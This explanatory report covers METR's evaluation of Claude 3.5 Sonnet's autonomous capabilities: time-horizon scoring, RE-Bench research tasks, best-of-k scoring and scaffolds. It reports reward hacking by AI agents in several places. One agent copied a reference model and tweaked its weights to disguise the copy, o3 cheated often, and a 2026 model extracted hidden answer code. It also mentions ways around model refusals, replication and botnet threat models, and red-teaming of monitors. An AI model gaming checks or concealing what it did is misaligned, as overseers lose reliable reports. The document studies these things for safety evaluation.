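# METR's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's autonomous capabilities

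## What METR tested and why

On 30 October 2024 METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model made by Anthropic. METR wanted to measure how much work the model could do at a computer without human help. It gave the model general tasks in fields such as software and cybersecurity, and a smaller set of AI research tasks, then compared the results with those of human experts timed on the same tasks. The report covered the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in June, not the upgraded model that Anthropic had released under the same name eight days before the report appeared.

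This account draws on METR's earlier protocol, its later reports and papers, a talk by its founder, comments by its staff, and Anthropic's model documents. METR has revised its tasks and scoring since 2024, so each figure comes with its source.

### METR and its interest in autonomy

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022 as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the team. According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave the center, and it took its present name on 4 December. Barnes became head of research in April 2024 and held that post when the Sonnet report came out. She is now chief executive.

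The team's early work began with the criticism that benchmarks such as multiple-choice tests and programming contests are short and self-contained, while the harm an AI system could do depends on how it behaves in messy real environments. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) focused on an ability called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use the money to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change course when a plan fails. The researchers worried that thousands of copies running for years could pay for more copies, perhaps train better successors, and do serious damage even with crude crimes such as ransomware. The definition does not require the system to escape from its developer on its own, since somebody might steal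 or leak it.

By the following spring METR had widened its concern to any AI system that could carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck, even if a person gave the orders. It set out this scope in an example protocol for evaluators (METR, 2024). The hardest level of the protocol's task list includes finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet. METR also thought that AI systems that do AI research by themselves might be a greater concern than systems that acquire and pay for their own hardware. The protocol leaves out dangers that need little autonomy, such as convincing deepfakes or advice to someone building a biological weapon, so a low score on METR's tasks is no evidence about those dangers.

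METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the tasks are only loosely connected to particular threats and measure something closer to a general ability to do professional engineering and research alone. They can still provide evidence about dangerous abilities. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they considered easier than surviving independently in the real world, and were fairly confident that a system that could survive this way would solve most or all of them. Failing the tasks is therefore evidence that a system lacks that ability, though passing them does not establish that it has it.

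METR's protocol offered one deliberately cautious threshold for judging a model safe. A model whose overall score corresponds to less than an hour of human work seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. Barnes was less cautious in her October 2024 talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*. She felt "pretty fine" about models that fall short of what a human can do in a day, and would probably have extended that to weeks, though she found it hard to say. She reasoned that a system unable to pursue a goal coherently for a day has a large handicap in almost any scenario. Both judgments assume that the test has brought out the model's full abilities.

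### Two models, one name

Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and people confused them at the time. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* has an update for the first, dated 20 June 2024, and another for its upgrade, dated 22 October. METR's list of reports puts "original" after the June model's name. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested the October model, called it "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" in its report, US AISI (2024). Barnes, showing graphs with both models on them, asked, "Anthropic, could you please fix your naming schemes?" This report calls the June release Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) and the October release Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New).

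The models differed enough in ability that it matters which one a quoted score refers to. Anthropic's October *Model Card Addendum* reports that the old model solved 33.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, and the new one solved 49.0%. On Anthropic's internal coding test, the old model scored 64% and the new one 78%.

METR's report on the old model belongs to a series. The publication dates below come from METR's *Evaluation reports*, with Anthropic's two releases added.

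| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) |
| 7 August 2024 | METR reports on OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| 12 September 2024 | METR reports on OpenAI's o1-preview |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| 30 October 2024 | METR reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) |
| 31 January 2025 | METR reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and OpenAI's o1 |

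The October report was METR's third in twelve weeks, and neither of the first two had raised alarm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), METR's August work compared GPT-4o with humans working under different time limits and did not find a significant increase in the relevant abilities over GPT-4. In September, METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated. METR added that it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities, a reservation that applies to all testing of this kind.

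### From an instruction to a score

A language model only produces text. To let it act, evaluators connect it to a program called a scaffold, which turns its text into actions on a computer and feeds the results back. METR tests the combination of model and scaffold, which is called an agent.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a later METR paper, describes an example task named munge_data. The task is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The agent isn't given the conversion rules and has to work them out from example files.

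The scaffold first sends the model a prompt with this goal and a list of the kinds of action available, such as running a command. In the design that Kinniment and colleagues describe, the model may write out some reasoning before writing its next action. For munge_data, a sensible first action would be a command to print the example files. The scaffold runs the command on a virtual machine, adds the command and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The model can then draft a script, run it on the examples, find that one field comes out wrong, and fix the rule. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or the run hits a limit.

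In 2023, a human scored each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The tasks in the 2025 paper are scored automatically, and for a task like munge_data the pass mark is the same target that METR set for the human experts. A single run is weak evidence, because METR had found that results could vary widely between runs even with the same agent and prompt. Kwa and colleagues therefore ran each agent about eight times on each task. Four passes out of eight would be a success rate of 50%.

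The meaning of a 50% success rate depends on how hard the task is. METR judges this with a human baseline, which is the time or score a human expert achieves on the same task in a similar environment. The experts in the 2025 paper were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who had about five years' experience on average but no prior knowledge of the particular task. METR timed them and averaged the successful attempts for each task, which gave 56 minutes for munge_data. The baseline doesn't depend on the agent's speed, so it would be the same whether an agent passed in five minutes or used an unreasonable amount of computation.

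(The pass mark, the eight runs and the averaging are rules from 2025. The loop of prompt, action and output goes back to METR's first agents.)

An agent that fails because it submits its script without running it on the examples may be unable to do the task, or it may only need a sentence in the prompt telling it to check its work. Evaluators find out through elicitation, which means adjusting the prompt, the scaffold or the model's training to bring out the model's best performance. Barnes listed early submission, wrong formatting and refusals on ethical grounds among the failures that are obvious to anyone who reads the transcript. When a model refused a task by writing that it could not complete it, Kinniment and colleagues had the human overseer replace that sentence with one announcing a plan, and the model usually carried on from there.

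Such repairs could tailor the agent to the test tasks. METR's protocol tries to prevent this by having evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks and then measure it on another. To decide when to stop improving it, evaluators consider whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score. If so, the elicitation was inadequate.

### The arrangement with Anthropic

METR lists the October report as a "partnership". It uses the other label, "no company involvement", for models such as DeepSeek-V3 that it tested without their developer. METR says it runs the whole series to understand what the models can do and to try out ways for outsiders to evaluate them.

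METR takes no payment for the work. It acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which they meter use. Donations provide most of its funding, and it now refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers, whose consent any evaluator needs to test a model before release or with its safeguards off.

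Anthropic mentioned METR in the documents for both Sonnets, in one brief statement each. It wrote in the June *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* that METR had done "an initial exploration of the model's autonomy-relevant capabilities", referring to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old). METR had therefore done some work on that model by its release, more than four months before the public report.

The October statement is less clear. Anthropic wrote that it had "collaborated with METR to conduct an independent assessment", without naming the model. The preceding sentence is about testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, and the document introduces that model and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the natural reading is that METR assessed the new Sonnet. A reader who saw the addendum on 22 October and METR's report on 30 October could easily have thought the report was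 the assessment Anthropic mentioned, but METR's report on the new model came three months later.

Neither addendum gives a result from METR. Anthropic used its own assessments to place the old model at AI Safety Level 2, the company's category for models without a risk of catastrophic harm. To assess autonomy, it tested whether the model could write code that passes preset software tests. It judged the new model in much the same way. Neither addendum indicates that METR's findings affected these decisions.

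Outside testers' limited access had already drawn criticism. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the June release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the UK institute had probably received only shallow access, because Anthropic described its methods for getting around refusals as internal. An evaluator with shallow access could miss abilities that users would later find with more time and better techniques. The post criticizes only the UK institute's access and draws no conclusion about METR's.

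In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes said that evaluators usually sign a nondisclosure agreement with an AI company, get some access to the model, and have no authority to warn people if something is wrong. She was speaking about AI companies in general and did not single out Anthropic's terms. Asked what METR would do if a model reached a frightening score, she said it would mostly run more tests to check that the score had been interpreted correctly, and would alert those with a legal right to know. She added that government agencies were beginning to have powers that METR lacked.

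She also warned the audience not to assume that METR was watching all the companies and would raise the alarm, because it was short of skilled staff and the labs "aren't always that compliant". She wanted the companies to give much more access and to publish their own evaluations and results. METR has since gained some of that access. In March 2026 it described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

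## General tasks measured in human working time

METR measures a model's general ability in human working time. A model with a score of 30 minutes would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes. The score is based on METR's general autonomy suite, whose tasks cover cyberattacks, AI research, software engineering and the skills a system would need to survive and copy itself.

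### What the tasks are like

METR described the suite in detail in early 2025, when it tested two DeepSeek models. The 83 tasks in METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* include the seven RE-Bench tasks, which are long AI research problems. METR had used the other 76 on o1-preview in September 2024, seven weeks before it reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old), so the October suite was probably similar.

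The 76 general tasks belong to 30 task families, which are groups of tasks that share a setup and a scoring system. METR gives the example of a web hacking family, where one task might involve SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) and another cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers).

The shortest tasks take a person five minutes and the longest take eight hours, though few take more than four hours. Kwa and colleagues give examples from HCAST, a later METR collection of the same kind. In a nine-minute task, the agent finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it writes GPU code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

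METR deliberately made these tasks, like its 2023 tasks, easier than the dangerous activities they represent. It also included some generic tasks, because it expected a model without general competence to fail at the dangerous work too. It keeps most of the tasks private so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

A program scores every task, which makes hundreds of runs practical but rules out work whose quality a program can't check, and METR acknowledges that it made some tasks much tidier than their real equivalents. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up or a need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. On HCAST, each extra feature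 was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. The researchers picked features they expected to trouble current models, which may exaggerate the effect. Even so, a model that can do half of METR's 30-minute tasks would probably do worse on ordinary professional work of the same length.

### How long the tasks take people

METR calls the experts it times "baseliners". Most had to pass a moderately difficult test in software engineering, AI research or cybersecurity, and could then attempt only tasks in that field or tasks that needed no special expertise. They connected to the same kind of virtual machine as the agent. Unlike the agent, they could look things up on the web, but METR barred them from using language models or downloading files onto the machine.

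In the DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, no baseliner had succeeded at 12 of the tasks, which needed expertise the baseliners lacked. For three of those, METR used times from less rigorous quality checks. For the other nine, its staff examined the task and estimated a time. A month later, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* used estimated times for 18 tasks. METR had stopped using the quality-check times, and had also decided that estimates were fairer for the RE-Bench tasks, where it had timed people under different rules.

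Most tasks had only a few human attempts, and METR warned that times varied substantially between people. Kwa and colleagues combined the times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For two people who took 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75.

Averaging only the successful attempts can make a task look shorter than it is. Suppose one expert solves a task in an hour and two others give up after four. METR would rate it as a one-hour task, although most of the experts could not do it in that time, and a model that failed it would look worse than it should. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and think it is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They still left the failures out, because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to a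 model. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and switch to tasks where they could expect to earn more.

The size of this bias depends on how one treats the failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' scores by 28–47%. The scores would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's baseliners were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual people differ from each other.

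Another weakness makes the models look better: the baseliners were new to each task, and people who know a project work much faster. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 never completed it in about 30 attempts. The models' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A score of 30 minutes therefore refers to work that takes a capable newcomer half an hour, but may take someone who knows the code only a few minutes.

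The newcomer's time also includes reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on these activities.

### Turning successes and failures into minutes

By February 2025, METR was converting a model's results into human working time. It first ran the model on each task, usually five or more times, and counted a run as a success if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1. METR admitted that this threshold was too high for some tasks and too low for others, and in the DeepSeek-R1 evaluation it set a separate threshold for each task.

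METR then reduced the influence of large task families, since a model that can do one web hacking task can probably do others. It divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task gets a third of its original weight, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

Finally, METR fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The score is the task length at which that probability is 50%. METR later named this the 50% time horizon.

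Here is an invented model whose curve follows this formula, with *t* as the human time in minutes:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.7 × log₂(t/30)))

At 30 minutes the logarithm is zero and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so this model has a 50% time horizon of 30 minutes. The number 0.7 sets how steeply success falls with length. Here each doubling of the length cuts the odds of success roughly in half, so at 60 minutes the odds are about one to two, a probability of 33%. The probability reaches 80% at about 7.6 minutes, so anyone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can rely on it only for tasks about a quarter as long as its 50% time horizon.

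Real models show a similar drop. In the DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, no model reached 80% success on tasks longer than 20 minutes, and METR noted that automating AI research might require high reliability. Kwa and colleagues later found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Even these 80% figures may be too high. Tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. According to the critique *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the hard tasks lower a model's reliability more than the easy ones raise it, and METR's 80% horizons are roughly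 ten times too long.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) among its contemporaries

METR found that DeepSeek-V3 had a horizon of slightly over 30 minutes and judged it to be "on par with" Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old), which puts the old Sonnet at about half an hour by the February 2025 method. In its January 2025 report, METR matched the new Sonnet to about an hour of human work, and o1 to about two hours after tailoring an agent to it.

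Kwa and colleagues measured the same models again for their time-horizon paper and got lower figures throughout.

| Model | METR's reports, January–February 2025 | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | significantly below DeepSeek-V3 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | on par with DeepSeek-V3 (slightly over 30 minutes) | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | about 1 hour | 29 minutes |
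| o1 | about 2 hours, with a tailored agent | 39 minutes |

The paper used a different mix of tasks, including 66 that take a person a minute at most, and it set a pass mark for each task. These changes could account for much of the drop, though the published figures don't separate their effects. The old Sonnet still ranked above GPT-4o and below its successor, so METR's evidence for that order is stronger than its evidence for any particular number of minutes.

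If the usual ratio between the two horizons holds for the old Sonnet, it could do tasks with 80% reliability only if they take humans about three to five minutes or less.

The horizon also depends on the source of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python issues, and got a horizon of 6 minutes for the old Sonnet and 17 minutes for the new one. The human times for that benchmark are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. When METR's contractors tried four issues estimated to take under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

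Differences in horizon can make two models look further apart than they are. The new Sonnet's horizon in the paper is about 60% longer than the old one's, but its average success rate on the HCAST tasks was 46%, against 38% for the old one. Fithian (2026) offers an explanation in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He re-estimated how task difficulty for AI varies with human working time, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that it rises only slightly between 2 and 30 minutes. Both Sonnets' horizons fall in that range, where a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a great deal.

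### The measure since 2025

In the time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues used METR's score to track progress. They added older models and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They were more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models' figures together. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since treating the human times differently never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

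Changing the tasks had a larger effect. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and its table of old and new values lists no new value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old). On the new tasks, GPT-4o's estimate fell from about 9 minutes to 6, while the estimate for the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 56. The old Sonnet's ability lies between theirs, so its 18-minute estimate would probably have fallen somewhat too.

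By then METR was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. This made estimates for the best models imprecise. In March, Cotra (2026), who had since joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With so little data on long tasks, the estimates also depended more on details of the analysis. That month METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

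In June, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was almost meaningless because it depended so heavily on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on its standard agent. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when the runs were discarded, and to more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

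On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 130 times the old Sonnet's 18 minutes, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

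The update also included tasks that require judgment, which the 2024 suite had largely left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

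## AI research tasks scored against experts

A pass mark suits a task like munge_data, which has a right answer. It suits AI research less well, because a researcher often starts with something that works and tries to make it faster or more accurate, with no obvious point at which the job is done. METR built seven tasks of this open-ended kind and published them in November 2024 as RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark. Neev Parikh, a member of METR's technical staff, went through them in a December 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*

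| Task | What the agent tries to improve |
|---|---|
| Optimize a kernel | The speed of a small program that runs on a GPU |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | The speed of a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does |
| Restricted architecture | The accuracy of a language model built without division or exponentiation |
| Fix embedding | The accuracy of a language model whose table of word representations METR has scrambled |
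| Scaling law experiment | A prediction, based on small training runs, of the best settings for a larger one |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | How often a stronger model prefers GPT-2's answers to a baseline's |
| Rust scaffolding | GPT-3.5's success at programming contest problems in the language Rust |

In the kernel task, the agent gets a simple, slow version of a function and has to write a faster one. It may use any programming language, and tests check that the new version still computes the right result. Speed gains come from details such as arranging data in memory so that the GPU can fetch it quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview produced the fastest kernel of any participant, human or AI. METR's staff later wrote a better one by combining ideas from o1-preview's kernel and the human solutions.

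One task asks the agent to build a language model without using division. Such a model has no practical use. METR banned division because there are many online tutorials on building ordinary language models, and an agent could have repeated one from memory. Standard components such as layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, require division, so the agent has to work out what such a component is for and find another way to do the same job.

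### Scores and experts

The program the agent starts with scores 0. A score of 1 corresponds to a reference solution by the task's designer, usually someone with expertise in the area who had spent several days or a week on it. An agent that gets halfway between the two on the task's measure scores about 0.5, and one that beats the reference scores more than 1. METR deliberately left some easy improvements in the starting programs so that weak agents would not all score 0. Going from 0.4 to 0.8 is therefore harder than going from 0 to 0.4.

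METR later reported human data from 71 eight-hour runs by 61 experts, with an average score of 0.64. In her October 2024 talk, Barnes mentioned about 44 expert days, so the data set was still growing around the time of the Sonnet report.

METR recruited the experts from its staff's professional networks, applicants for its research jobs, and graduate programs, and matched them to tasks in their own areas. It let them use language models, which it did not allow for people doing the general tasks. METR asked the experts to reach a good score within two hours and their best possible score by the eighth, and it acknowledges that pursuing both aims may have hurt their results at both points.

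Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR could not recruit the best people in the field, many of whom work at leading AI companies. He expected the agents to rank lower if it could.

### The old Sonnet levels off

Barnes showed two graphs of scores on these tasks over time. One, which she introduced as the version she would use to make the audience feel "as non-scared as possible", compared a single eight-hour attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) with the work of some of the better human experts. The humans started slowly, then reached much higher scores and looked as if they would have kept improving with more time. The old Sonnet's scores levelled off, and it could not use extra hours or GPU time to improve them.

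Parikh described the same pattern across the models METR tested. People spend most of the first two hours reading and understanding the task. A model writes a solution in the first three minutes, runs it, and may have made progress within 15 minutes, but then it often gets stuck repeating its initial approach. In one run, an agent kept running out of GPU memory and never learned to manage it. Other agents made an unfounded assumption and never revisited it, so their work got steadily worse.

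Barnes guessed that a model continues from whatever is already in its transcript, so a mistake there makes further confusion likely. Parikh did not think lost information was the main problem. METR saved long outputs in files that the agent could reopen, but he could not recall seeing an agent reopen one.

Barnes's other graph, the one she would show to scare people, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It split the eight hours into separate 30-minute attempts, each with 30 minutes of GPU time, and counted only the best one. The new Sonnet did far better this way than in one long run. The old Sonnet also improved, but less. Barnes said the two models' results weren't that different without the split. The contrast between her graphs therefore comes mostly from how the agent spent its eight hours, and less from the newer model.

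### What best-of-k does to a score

Running *k* separate attempts and keeping the highest score is called best-of-k. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Best-of-k helps a model that succeeds occasionally much more than one that almost never succeeds. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in half an hour, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts works is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. With a 1% chance per attempt, it is only about 15%.

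The effect on an average score can be just as large. A hypothetical agent that scores 0.8 in one attempt out of ten and 0 in the rest would average 0.08, but its best score in 16 attempts would average about 0.65, roughly the same as METR's human experts.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. METR does wipe the environment between attempts, so mistakes don't carry over, but all 16 attempts come from the same model and share its weaknesses. If an agent averages 10% because it finds some tasks fairly easy and others impossible, repeated attempts help less than the formula predicts.

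METR scored the humans the same way for budgets above eight hours. Its 16-hour human score is the better of two different experts' runs, and its 32-hour score is the best of four. METR drew many random samples from the people who had attempted the task, took the best score in each sample, and averaged them. Nobody worked for 16 hours, and someone who did could build on the first eight, so METR acknowledges that the method may not show how well people would do with more time.

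At eight hours, the leading models of late 2024 scored between about the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human experts, with best-of-k scoring used where it helped the models. With 64 hours, the best agents averaged a score of about 0.6, slightly below the average expert's score at eight hours, but used far more GPU time. In its report on DeepSeek-V3, METR placed that model at the 24th percentile and judged it substantially worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old). By that scoring, the old Sonnet was somewhere above the bottom quarter of experts.

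### Whether the comparison is fair

Parikh's main argument for best-of-k scoring is that it gives the agent no extra resources when the total time is fixed. Sixteen half-hour attempts use the same GPU time as one eight-hour attempt, and if a model works better in short bursts, it is sensible to run it that way. The agent also doesn't need a hidden judge to pick its best attempt, because on most of the tasks both humans and agents could check their scores as they worked.

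The agents also cost less than humans. The interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution quoted METR's figures for an average eight-hour run, in which the agent's tokens cost $123, about a fifteenth of a human's pay. That excludes the cost of GPUs, which quickly reduces the proportional saving on tasks that need several of them.

The objection is that most work has no running score and no way to start over. Barnes contrasted a sandbox, where a failed attempt does no harm, with an AI system running an entire research organization, where one unnoticed mistake could ruin everything else. Parikh made a similar point about actions that are hard to reverse. An agent can't benefit from 16 attempts if it gets only one chance or can't tell which attempt was good.

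In October, Barnes was undecided about whether single-run or best-of-k performance was the better measure, and said she had been thinking about the question for only a few days. She distinguished between two threats. A rogue system trying to gain resources while people try to stop it has to be robust, so its performance in a single run seems the better guide. A company that wants to speed up its AI research can build an environment in which failures do little harm, so best-of-k may be close to the performance it would get. She also expected the gap between the two measures to close on tasks that are easy to score and restart, because developers can train a model on its own best attempts until it performs that well in a single run.

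On this reasoning, the levelling-off is good evidence that the old Sonnet could not have pursued a goal on its own for a day, but weaker evidence about how much it could have contributed to a well-organized lab.

### Thin data and broken rules

Seven tasks is a small set, as Parikh acknowledged, and METR soon had to drop one. In the scaling law experiment, models often did well by luck, picking good numbers that they would not have thought to vary. Keeping the best of many attempts rewards such luck, so METR left the task out of its RE-Bench scores in early 2025. METR also ran the old Sonnet only twice on Optimize LLM Foundry, though it ran its other agents at least four times on every task. Two runs give a poor estimate of a model's average score and an even poorer estimate of the best it can do.

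The same task produced a well-known case of cheating. The task was to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR checked that the resulting model was close to a reference model. One agent skipped the training, copied the reference model, and slightly altered some of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to simulate the effect. Barnes, who didn't say which model had done this, called it a very efficient way to match the reference, though not what METR wanted. Parikh considered it cheating but thought it might partly reflect a misunderstanding of the task. His interviewer was more worried by the altered weights, which looked to him like an attempt to hide what the agent had done.

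Cheating became much more common in later models. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on the general HCAST tasks and roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. On one task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the agent can see the entire scoring program, though the tasks are also harder and used a different scaffold. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, found cheating in all ten runs of one task, and in three of ten when an instruction described the situation more fully.

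METR also found a few cases of cheating by the new Sonnet. METR knew of only one human who had cheated in a similar way, even though the experts earned more for higher scores.

Best-of-k scoring counts only the best of k attempts, which makes cheating a bigger problem because a successful cheat tends to get the highest score. METR inspects unusually high scores by hand and removes the cheats it finds. In the restricted architecture task, however, models often used forbidden operations, and METR could not tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rules.

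### Agents in 2026

Agents have since outscored the reference solutions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company runs RE-Bench without the two tasks that need internet access and gives the agent 16 attempts of two hours each. It keeps the best attempt, except in the scaling law experiment, where the agent can't see its score and Google uses the average. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the fine-tuning script's runtime from 300 seconds to 47, half the reference solution's 94.

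Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold for AI research. The threshold is an early warning for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. Google evidently thinks that beating the experts' solutions on five tasks falls well short of full automation.

Results from single runs have improved even more. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses METR's published run logs, which record each run as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, has a success rate of 97%, compared with 9% for the new Sonnet and 8% for the old one. The small gap between the two Sonnets fits Barnes's remark that they were close without best-of-k. The lab doesn't give the pass mark, so these rates can't be converted into scores on METR's scale.

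Newer benchmarks with the same design cover many more problems. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 research problems from across the sciences. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the established expert solution on 86% of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both passed the experts within the first two hours. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods already known in the field.

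Agents score lower on tests with a more demanding standard. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) scored agents on 45 AI research tasks by how much of the gap they closed between a working baseline and the best possible score, such as 100% accuracy. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap. A perfect score may be unattainable, so this doesn't show that the agents were worse than people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared agents with human work by asking them to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

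## What the agent setup changed and what the tests could not rule out

METR did not give every model the same scaffold. A different scaffold could double a score, so a low score may be due to a weak scaffold as well as a weak model.

### The scaffolds

The simplest scaffold METR used in this period was Modular, which runs the loop described for munge_data one command at a time. Kwa and colleagues used Modular for both Sonnets and most other models in their 2025 paper. The paper lists scaffolds only for its own runs, so it doesn't show which one METR used for the general tasks in October 2024.

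Triframe makes the model consider several options before each action. The model writes a plan, then three commands that follow the plan and, for variety, three that ignore it. It rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. On munge_data, the plan might be to compare two example files field by field. If the command for that comparison gets ratings of 2 and 1 and the next best gets 1 and 1, the scaffold runs the comparison. Each action therefore takes one plan, six commands and twelve ratings, but the model can discard a bad idea before acting on it.

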